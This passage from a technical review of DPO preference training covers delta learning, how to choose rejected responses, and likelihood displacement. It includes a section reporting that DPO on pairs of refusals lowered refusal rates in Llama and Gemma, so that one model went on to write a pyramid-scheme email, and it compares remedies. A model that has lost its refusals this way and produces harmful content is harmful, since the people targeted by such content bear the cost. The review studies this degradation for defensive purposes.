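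The two effects are closer in size on the other four benchmarks, where changing the rejected response moves the average by 2.1 points and changing the preferred one moves it by 2.9. High-over-worst pairs beat three of the four datasets that use the best preferred responses. Even training on the low-over-worst pairs roughly doubles the starting AlpacaEval score.

With OpenAssistant prompts, AlpacaEval scores rose from 15.2 to 20.9 as the preferred response improved. They stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 for every dataset with the best preferred responses. Training on pairs that ranked a low-quality response above the worst one also lowered the IFEval score, from 74.3 to 66.5.

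In the second grid, better preferred responses also mean wider gaps. Pan's team therefore built UltraFeedback datasets that change one factor and hold the other roughly constant:

| What changes | From | To | AlpacaEval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred score, with a gap of about 3.5 | −5.15 | −2.98 | 24.3 → 33.0 | 8.7 |
| Preferred score, with a gap of about 1.4 | −6.59 | −3.56 | 21.3 → 28.4 | 7.1 |
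| Gap, with the same preferred responses | 1.92 | 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 | 1.4 |
| Gap, with the same preferred responses | 1.34 | 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the gap widens by 3.2 points, more than either increase in the preferred score, but the gain is the smallest, so unequal steps don't explain the difference. This is the best evidence for Pan's position. But none of these datasets has an average gap close to zero, so the test doesn't measure how much harm a very small gap does.

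### Rejected responses from the current model

Pan and colleagues also considered keeping the preferred responses fixed while sampling every rejected response afresh from the current model. In this setup, DPO comes close to SFT on the preferred responses.

While margins are near zero, every pair has a weight of about 0.5, so the rejected responses contribute the average gradient of the log-probability of the model's own samples. That average is zero:

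$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time, it will often produce "Canberra" as the rejected response, but each push against such a likely answer is small. It produces "Sydney" less often, and each push against it is larger. The two effects cancel exactly. What remains is the SFT gradient and a weak KL penalty that comes from small differences in the weights:

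$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The cancellation requires new samples from the model after every update. With a single batch sampled from the starting model, the cancellation is exact only at the first step and becomes less accurate as margins grow.

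With OpenAssistant prompts, this form of DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.7 for SFT on the same preferred responses. With UltraFeedback prompts, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8. The two methods' scores differed by no more than a point on any other benchmark.

Comparing the same SFT runs with ordinary DPO shows how much DPO gains from its rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO with best-over-worst pairs reached 36.5 on AlpacaEval, and SFT on the best responses achieved nearly all of that improvement. On the other four benchmarks, SFT raised the average from 65.0 to 68.1 and DPO raised it to 71.2, so imitation accounts for only about half of the gain.

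### Learning from weaker models

Geng's team began with a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the best remaining model was Vicuna 33B. They then trained two Llama models that were stronger than any of the remaining sources. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

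| Model | Before | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training on the preferred responses alone with SFT harmed both models, but using DPO to contrast the same responses with worse ones helped. The difference was largest on IFEval, where the 8B model scored 78.2 before training, 59.9 after SFT, and 81.1 after DPO.

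A further test ensured that no preferred response was better than the model's own. For 50,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the preferred response and its 3B sibling wrote the rejected one, both by always choosing the likeliest next token. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. When the team reversed the labels, DPO lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain didn't come from DPO training as such. These differences are small, but they go in the directions that the hypothesis predicts. (In a later section, a test with bold headings gives a much more dramatic example.)

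### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The same team then compared Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from two small models, labelled by size as described earlier. The average in the last column below excludes AlpacaEval.

| Preference data | All 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 64.7 |
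| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 66.1 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 66.1 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched Tülu 3's, even though GPT-4o rated its preferred responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The cheap dataset's lead of 0.4 comes from AlpacaEval alone. Geng's team reports the best of five training runs for this dataset, following Tülu 3's practice of picking the best run. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data.

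Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only in a limited sense. It averages 57.5 on the 11 benchmarks, slightly more than the Tülu model it helped to train, and scores twice as high on the competition problems in MATH (63.1 against 31.2). The Tülu model's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from a better source. IFEval is a better example of delta learning, because Qwen scores 64.0 on it but its pairs raised the Tülu model's score from 71.3 to 78.6.

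The size rule matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar average, 62.9. But size is a poor guide to safety. Across three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.6 and the smaller 1.5B model 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered the Tülu model's average from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on Tülu 3's data. Geng and colleagues suggest that the larger model was worse at this skill, so the pairs trained the Tülu model in the wrong direction.

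### Where the gains level off

Geng's team formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and built a dataset with 100,000 prompts from each pair. They used GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, to measure the average quality gap between preferred and rejected responses. The trained model's average score rose with the gap up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own data followed the same pattern. The dataset with preferred responses from the 1.5B model did worse than its gap would predict, probably because that model is much weaker than the trained model.

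Two datasets left the model worse than before training, even though their preferred responses came from the 72B model, the strongest available, so good preferred responses are not sufficient. The rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model. Training on these datasets lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses, for reasons the next section explains. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

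They also compared the best DPO result for each preferred model with SFT on that model's responses. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and stronger models helped more. With DPO, better preferred responses made little further difference once they reached the trained model's own level. This levelling off is more convincing because the comparison favoured the 72B model, which had six chances to produce a best result while the 3B model had only two. DPO with 3B preferred responses even beat SFT on 72B responses, though the Tülu model had already been through SFT on strong data, so further SFT may have had little effect.

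### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. Each input is a random vector of $d$ numbers. A model is also a vector, $\theta$, and it outputs 1 if the inner product of $\theta$ and the input is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct outputs are those of a perfect model, $\theta^*$. Accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. For example, an angle of 36°, a fifth of 180°, gives a 20% error rate.

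Two teachers answer each input. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. The two gradients cancel when the teachers agree, so the student changes only on inputs where they disagree, moving towards the better teacher's answer. That answer is sometimes wrong, but averaged over all inputs, the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length one.

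Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher make with $\theta^*$. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their scaled vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represent their errors. Training improves the student at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

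The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the errors the student already makes. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

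The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then falls toward 57% with endless training. That is below both teachers, so the proof uses early stopping. The gain is larger when the teachers make similar mistakes, because those cancel in the difference. If the cosine between their errors is 0.9, the peak rises to 81.6%. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same model family. However, the theorem covers logistic regression rather than language models, and its proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model.

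### How far the two positions agree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan's conclusions rest mainly on AlpacaEval, which makes up only one-eleventh of Geng's average. Geng's own AlpacaEval scores vary just as much with the source of the pairs, from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three cheap datasets. The average of the other ten benchmarks ranges only from 63.6 to 66.1.

Pan's four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval show some of the levelling off that Geng reports. With the worst response always rejected, raising the preferred response from low to high adds 2.1 points to their average. Raising it from high to best adds only 0.8, though this is a bigger step in reward score. On AlpacaEval, the same two steps add 5.1 and 5.6 points.

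The teams also studied different ranges of quality. Geng's claim applies to preferred responses that are not much worse than the model's own. Pan's low-quality datasets may well fall below that level, since both of the ones used in the gap test lowered the model's IFEval score. Geng's grid also includes much smaller gaps relative to its range, and the datasets with those gaps failed. The two teams used different judges to score responses, so a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale has no known equivalent on Pan's.

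The two teams also used different losses. Geng's team divided each response's change in log-probability by its length in tokens and used a beta of 5 or 10. For a 700-token response, this is equivalent to a beta of about 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary loss, far below Pan's 0.1. In Pan's formula, a smaller beta amplifies the ratio between the sources, which should make it easier for the trained model to surpass the preferred responses. Neither team tested whether this affected its results.

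Together, the results suggest that preferred responses should be about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Improving the preferred responses beyond that still raises chat scores considerably but helps other skills much less.

### Which of many samples to reject

A developer who samples many responses from one model can choose both how good the preferred response is and how far it is ahead of the rejected one. The usual recipe pairs the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that, with this recipe, increasing the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve results and sometimes made them worse.

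They then drew 200 samples for each UltraFeedback prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the reward scores. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. The seven responses form 21 pairs, and they trained four models on each of the resulting datasets. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval scores when the preferred response was always the highest-scoring one.

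| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B, SFT only | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B, SFT only | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

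Because the preferred responses are identical within each column, only the gap changes. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, training with a very small gap gained almost nothing, while a moderate gap raised the score by more than 20 points. Widening the gap further made no difference until the lowest sample was used as the rejected response, which made the result worse. Pan's test may have found such a small effect because all its gaps were in the range where widening makes little difference.

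The same experiment supports Pan's claim about quality. With the gap held at two standard deviations, moving both responses up the scale raised the Llama Instruct score from 38.8 to 43.7 and then 47.8. Both SFT-only models improved in the same way. Mistral Instruct rose from 24.8 to 29.6 but then fell to 26.8.

Xiao and colleagues say it is crucial to choose a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. This choice worked best for all four models in the table, but for Llama Instruct it was only 0.4 points better than choosing one at the mean. Avoiding the extremes seems to matter more than hitting that exact point. Pairing the highest and lowest samples gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of overfitting.

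Their practical rule is to prefer the highest-scoring of all the samples drawn and reject the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but this hardly matters if the curve is flat there. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.1 under this rule and 42.0 when the rejected response was the lowest of all 400. An earlier team had reached 48.2 with only five samples per prompt, so generating 80 times as many added less than a point.

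### Tests from 2026

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended delta learning to models that write out long reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems with pairs that preferred responses from one small reasoning model, s1-7B, to those from a smaller one, s1-3B, without checking any answers. The result was similar to that of DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. SFT on the s1-7B responses made the model worse.

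When s1-3B always wrote the rejected response, using stronger models for the preferred response hardly changed mathematics scores but steadily improved science and coding. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the two responses. When a judge rated how well each reasoning step followed from the last, s1-7B scored 0.96 points out of 5 higher than s1-3B, and the strongest preferred models scored about 2 points higher. But the preferred responses also got better, so the experiment can't show whether the gains came from the wider gap or from the better responses. Among the pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, training on the 5,000 with the largest gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

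*Olmo 3* applied delta learning at the largest scale, mostly with the Qwen3 pairs described earlier. Some of the multi-turn data paired preferred responses from GPT-4o with rejected ones from GPT-3.5. In all these pairs, the preferred response came from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, so Ai2's good results are consistent with both positions.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports the clearest failure to replicate. It tested OLMo 2 1B, the model for which Ai2 had designed the prompts, on four benchmarks. Training on the original data, with responses from many models and a judge's labels, raised the average score by 4.80 points. Training on pairs drawn from only two models at a time lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The authors attribute this to stylistic differences between the two models, which predict the label regardless of quality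 (a later section examines this). The small size of OLMo 2 1B doesn't explain the failure, because pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B also gave lower average scores than the original data for all six other models tested, three of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The choice of pair may still account for some of the difference, since the paper didn't test Geng's best pair, which prefers responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

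*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs from 7B and 3B ZeroSearch models, which answer questions by searching for information, lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The study also checked labels that prefer the larger model's response against known answers. Only 18–24% of pairs in its datasets had one correct and one incorrect response, and in most of the others both were wrong. When exactly one response was correct, it came from the larger model in 85–89% of pairs from search tasks but only about two-thirds of pairs from reasoning tasks.

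## When the preferred response loses probability

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring in a dataset when training lowers the preferred responses' average log-probability, and in a single pair when $\Delta_w$ is negative.

The effect on the model depends on which other responses gain the lost probability, even though the training loss doesn't. Suppose "The capital is Canberra." becomes less likely. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia." gains that probability, the displacement is *benign*, because the new answer is as good as the old one. If "The capital is Melbourne." gains it, the displacement is *catastrophic*, the term Razin's team uses when probability moves to clearly worse responses.

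The definition covers the pairs a model trains on, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses in held-out test data lose probability too.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt quoted a statement about whether the end justifies the means and asked if the model would say it. They first used SFT to teach the models to answer in one word, then ran 100 steps of DPO on the prompt. They repeated this up to ten times with different prompts and dropped any run in which the loss ever rose.

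| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Different or opposite tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
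| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two responses had opposite meanings, the preferred token lost probability only to other spellings of the same word. (A word with a leading space is a different token from the same word without one.) When they had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never", some of the probability went to tokens such as "Yes". The preferred token also lost probability without the SFT stage, but "Yes" then gained at the expense of "No" only in Gemma.

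Each arrow shows the largest fall between any two points in a run, so the numbers look more alarming than they are. The paper's step-by-step results show that in four of the six rows, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. For Gemma, training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "No" by 0.84 on average, although it dipped partway through. The paper defines displacement by comparing the start with the end, so those four rows don't show it.

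The jump in "Yes" was also temporary. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 25, the probability of " no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90, so the model was giving the right answer in a different spelling. But this experiment trained on one prompt for a hundred steps, whereas in ordinary training a pair appears once or a few times, so training could easily end while "Yes" is still elevated.

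### How "Yes" can gain from training on "No"

Before it predicts a token, the network condenses the text so far into a *hidden state*, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has an *output vector* of the same length. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An example model has three tokens, and its hidden states and output vectors each contain two numbers. The output vectors are fixed at (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". A hidden state of about (2.14, 7.11) gives "No" a probability of 0.85, "Never" 0.10 and "Yes" 0.05.

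DPO on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which is (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0). A move of 2 in this direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2:

| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
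| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 63 |

The probability ratio of "No" to "Never" rises at every step, so the loss falls, yet the model ends up answering "Yes" three times out of four. The vectors for "No" and "Never" both have a 1 as their second component, which distinguishes them from "Yes", but subtracting one vector from the other removes it. The remaining difference happens to point towards "Yes".

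In a real model, training changes the output vectors too. It adds a multiple of the hidden state to the vector for "No" and subtracts the same amount from the vector for "Never", which directly raises the score of "No". If the output vectors in this example learned at the same rate as the hidden state, this increase would outweigh the effect of the change in the hidden state, and "No" would gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for training on one pair of single tokens: if the hidden state stays fixed and only the output vectors change, the preferred token cannot lose probability. The fall must therefore involve the hidden state, which nearly all of a large network's parameters affect. For this reason, they also doubt that the squeezing effect, the subject of the next section, fully explains displacement.

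Two of the paper's theorems generalise the example. According to the first, the preferred token tends to lose more probability when its output vector points in a similar direction to the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two. According to the second, the tokens whose vectors align best with that difference gain the most probability. In all six combinations of model and pair in the table of single-prompt tests, the difference had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector than parallel to it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma, these components had lengths of 3.14 and 0.16. Training therefore moved the hidden state in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector for "No", towards whichever tokens lay in that direction.

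The theorems describe the effect of an infinitesimal training step and assume that training can change each hidden state independently. Real hidden states all depend on the same network, so the theory needs an experimental check.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

A longer response involves a hidden state for each of its tokens. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred response's log-probability then also depends on the inner products between the hidden states of the two responses. They turn this into a measure of similarity, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* or CHES score. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ for the same in the rejected response:

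$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Suppose the preferred response has two tokens and its hidden states sum to (3, 1), so the last term is 10. A two-token rejected response whose states sum to (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4, and one whose states also sum to (3, 1) scores 0. A four-token rejected response with the same average state as the preferred response sums to (6, 2) and scores 20 − 10 = 10. Long rejected responses therefore tend to score higher even when they are no more similar to the preferred response. A *length-normalised* version uses averages instead of sums, so the last two responses both score 0.

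The score simplifies the theorem behind it. The theorem multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. Razin's team found that, on average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, and set them all to 1.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for a simpler explanation, that displacement comes from pairs with a small *edit distance*, in which only a few edits separate the two responses. One plausible mechanism involves the tokens after the first difference. Suppose the next token is the same in both responses, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.6 in the rejected one. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.4. If the two contexts depend on largely the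 same parameters, the net push is downward and the token loses probability in both responses. *Smaug* demonstrated such falls in controlled settings.

Razin and colleagues compared the two measures on ordinary preference data. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback, selected five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. For every model tested, preferred responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. When the researchers formed the groups by edit distance instead, preferred responses gained probability in almost all of them. The similarity of the two responses' final hidden states predicted the losses no better than edit distance did. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset with human labels.

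Edit distance can be a misleading predictor of displacement, whether it is large or small. "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme" are many edits apart, but the model may represent them similarly. Two identical responses have an edit distance of zero but cause no displacement, because their gradients cancel.

However, length may account for part of the CHES score's success. The rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, and the preferred response was often longer in low-scoring pairs. One of the lowest-scoring pairs contains a 508-token crab bisque recipe and a 16-token response with no recipe. The team's outcome measure, a response's total log-probability, also depends on length. A comparison with groups chosen by length difference alone would show how much the hidden states add beyond length.

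Similar internal representations may also explain why Geng's pairs from Qwen's 72B and 32B models failed, with both responses losing probability. Two strong models from one family probably write answers that a smaller model represents similarly, though this is a guess.

### Other explanations

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require similar responses. If the penalty in the RLHF objective is applied only to responses in the dataset, the objective still leads to the same DPO loss. Let $t$ be a response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The penalty for that response is then proportional to $t \log t$, which is zero at $t = 1 $ but negative below it, with a minimum at $1/e$, or about 0.37. Cutting the response's probability to 37% of its original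 value therefore lowers the penalty, and moving that probability to responses outside the dataset adds no penalty. If some response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward, the best policy never gives a response in the dataset more than 37% of its original probability. A preferred response that started at 0.10 would end at 0.037 or less.

The same loss also follows from the ordinary objective, whose penalty covers every response. The argument therefore shows that the loss *permits* displacement, much as Xu's three-response example did, but not that training will produce it. The argument also predicts that every recorded response will lose probability, whereas the preferred responses in Razin's runs gained probability in the groups with low CHES scores. But those runs lasted only 16 updates and were far from an optimum, so both accounts could be right about different stages of training.

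Other pairs in the dataset can also lower a preferred response's probability. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token responses, that a pair tends to push down its rejected token on other prompts as well, including prompts where that token is preferred. A pair with unrelated tokens can have the same effect by raising the probability of its own preferred token across prompts. Some drops in a preferred response's probability are corrections. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the model implies. If the model implies that a response should win 80% of its comparisons but it wins only 60%, its probability should fall.

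*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and treats displacement as part of learning a complex preference. Suppose a model gives one good answer half the time, and training teaches it to spread its answers evenly over ten good ones. The original answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 without any loss of quality. If preferred responses tend to be ones to which the model already assigns high probability, this spreading makes them less likely. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about tasks such as general instruction-following. The hypothesis fits benign displacement well, but it doesn't explain why probability would move from "No" to "Yes".

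A large drop in a response's total log-probability can also come from only a few of its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. If two tokens in a 40-token response each lose 3 in log-probability and the other 38 stay the same, the whole response becomes about 400 times less likely. This would be serious if the drop fell on an answer such as "Canberra", but not if it fell on an opening "Certainly".

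The effect also occurs outside DPO, even in methods that sample fresh responses throughout training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to a prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained very little probability under this method or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use search tools. In its theory, similarity between the hidden states of correct and incorrect responses is again a cause.

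### Training on refusals that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two models safer. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and followed DPO's original recipe:

1. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and set aside 15% for testing.
2. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt.
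3. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and the team preferred refusals.
4. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one.
5. Each model trained for one pass on its own pairs.

Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Before training, Llama twice refused, in slightly different words, to write an email urging retired women to join a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the email.

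This resembles training on "No" over "Never". Training on a pair of refusals raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, but the effects on what they share largely cancel, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to refuse. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices weren't the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. Training only on pairs in which neither response refused had a similar effect, though that is less surprising, because such pairs push the model towards a harmful answer.

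Xu's SafeRLHF model became safer but much less helpful when trained without pairs in which both responses were safe. Razin's team didn't try to preserve helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

When the preferred response refuses a request and the rejected one complies, the pair contains the contrast that two refusals lack. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used such pairs to train models in Hausa. DPO kept the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 100% and cut wrongful refusals of harmless ones to 11%. However, it undid most of what SFT had taught the models about refusing fluently, and the study rated 94–95% of the refusals after DPO as low quality. The results are consistent with Razin's explanation but don't test it directly, because the study didn't include pairs of two refusals.

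### Comparing the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the fall in refusals. First, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Second, they added an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. Third, they replaced the models' own samples with SORRY-Bench responses written by a varied set of other models, and used human labels to pair refusals with non-refusals. All three prevented the fall, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probabilities.

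| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering barely reduced displacement in Gemma, yet the model refused more often than before training, presumably because the probability moved to other refusals. How far the preferred response's probability falls is therefore a poor guide to the harm, and a developer who sees it falling in the training logs still has to read the model's outputs.

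The filter also kept only 5% of the roughly 370 training pairs, which is 18 or 19. At the batch size the team used, one pass over these is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. Part of the benefit may come from training less, although that can't explain why refusals rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A control with 18 random pairs would separate the effect of training less from the effect of which pairs the filter chose. The comparison with human-labelled pairs is also confounded, because the learning rate there was five times lower.

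The CHES filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. A developer can find those pairs from the judge's labels, without computing hidden states. It is less obvious which simple labels would identify similar responses for other kinds of preference, such as a more helpful tone. The quality gap probably won't work, because a wide gap doesn't guarantee dissimilar responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that responses in UltraFeedback pairs with larger rating gaps tended to be slightly more similar, as measured by a separate text-embedding model.

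Pang's team also tested two of the remedies on general chat data, using Llama 3 8B after SFT. DPO on all of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 3.7 to 9.4. After filtering by CHES score, the result was 8.1 with 90% of the pairs and 6.2 with half of them. Adding an SFT term gave only 4.3. Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes of training. The comparison comes from a paper that promotes a rival method, and a filter that discards half the data also halves the training. Razin's team had left open whether the filter helps with ordinary instruction-following, and so far it has not. They suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting, in which case the filter removes useful pairs without correcting a problem.

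Huang and Goyal improved results by selecting pairs with a large quality gap and few other differences, which also conflicts with the advice to choose very different responses. The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the responses differ in the behaviour the developer wants to change. For a developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests, a suitable pair would then be a refusal and a harmful answer of the same length and tone, rather than two refusals in different styles.

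The success of human-labelled pairs from other models may not carry over to other datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built preference data for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in several ways, trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often jailbreak prompts succeeded. The models were safest when trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst. They were least safe when trained on pairs that set a stronger model's response, or a human-chosen one, against their own. Pairs drawn from a pool of models gave intermediate results.

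This looks like the opposite of Razin's result, where self-sampled pairs did harm. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Razin's models already refused about three-quarters of the requests or more, and with only two samples per prompt, most pairs had no contrast. Wang's team picked the extremes from several samples, which makes a contrast more likely. In their least safe datasets, a response's source also revealed its label, a problem discussed in the section on unintended differences. Razin's human-labelled pairs avoided this because responses from the varied set of models could be either preferred or rejected.

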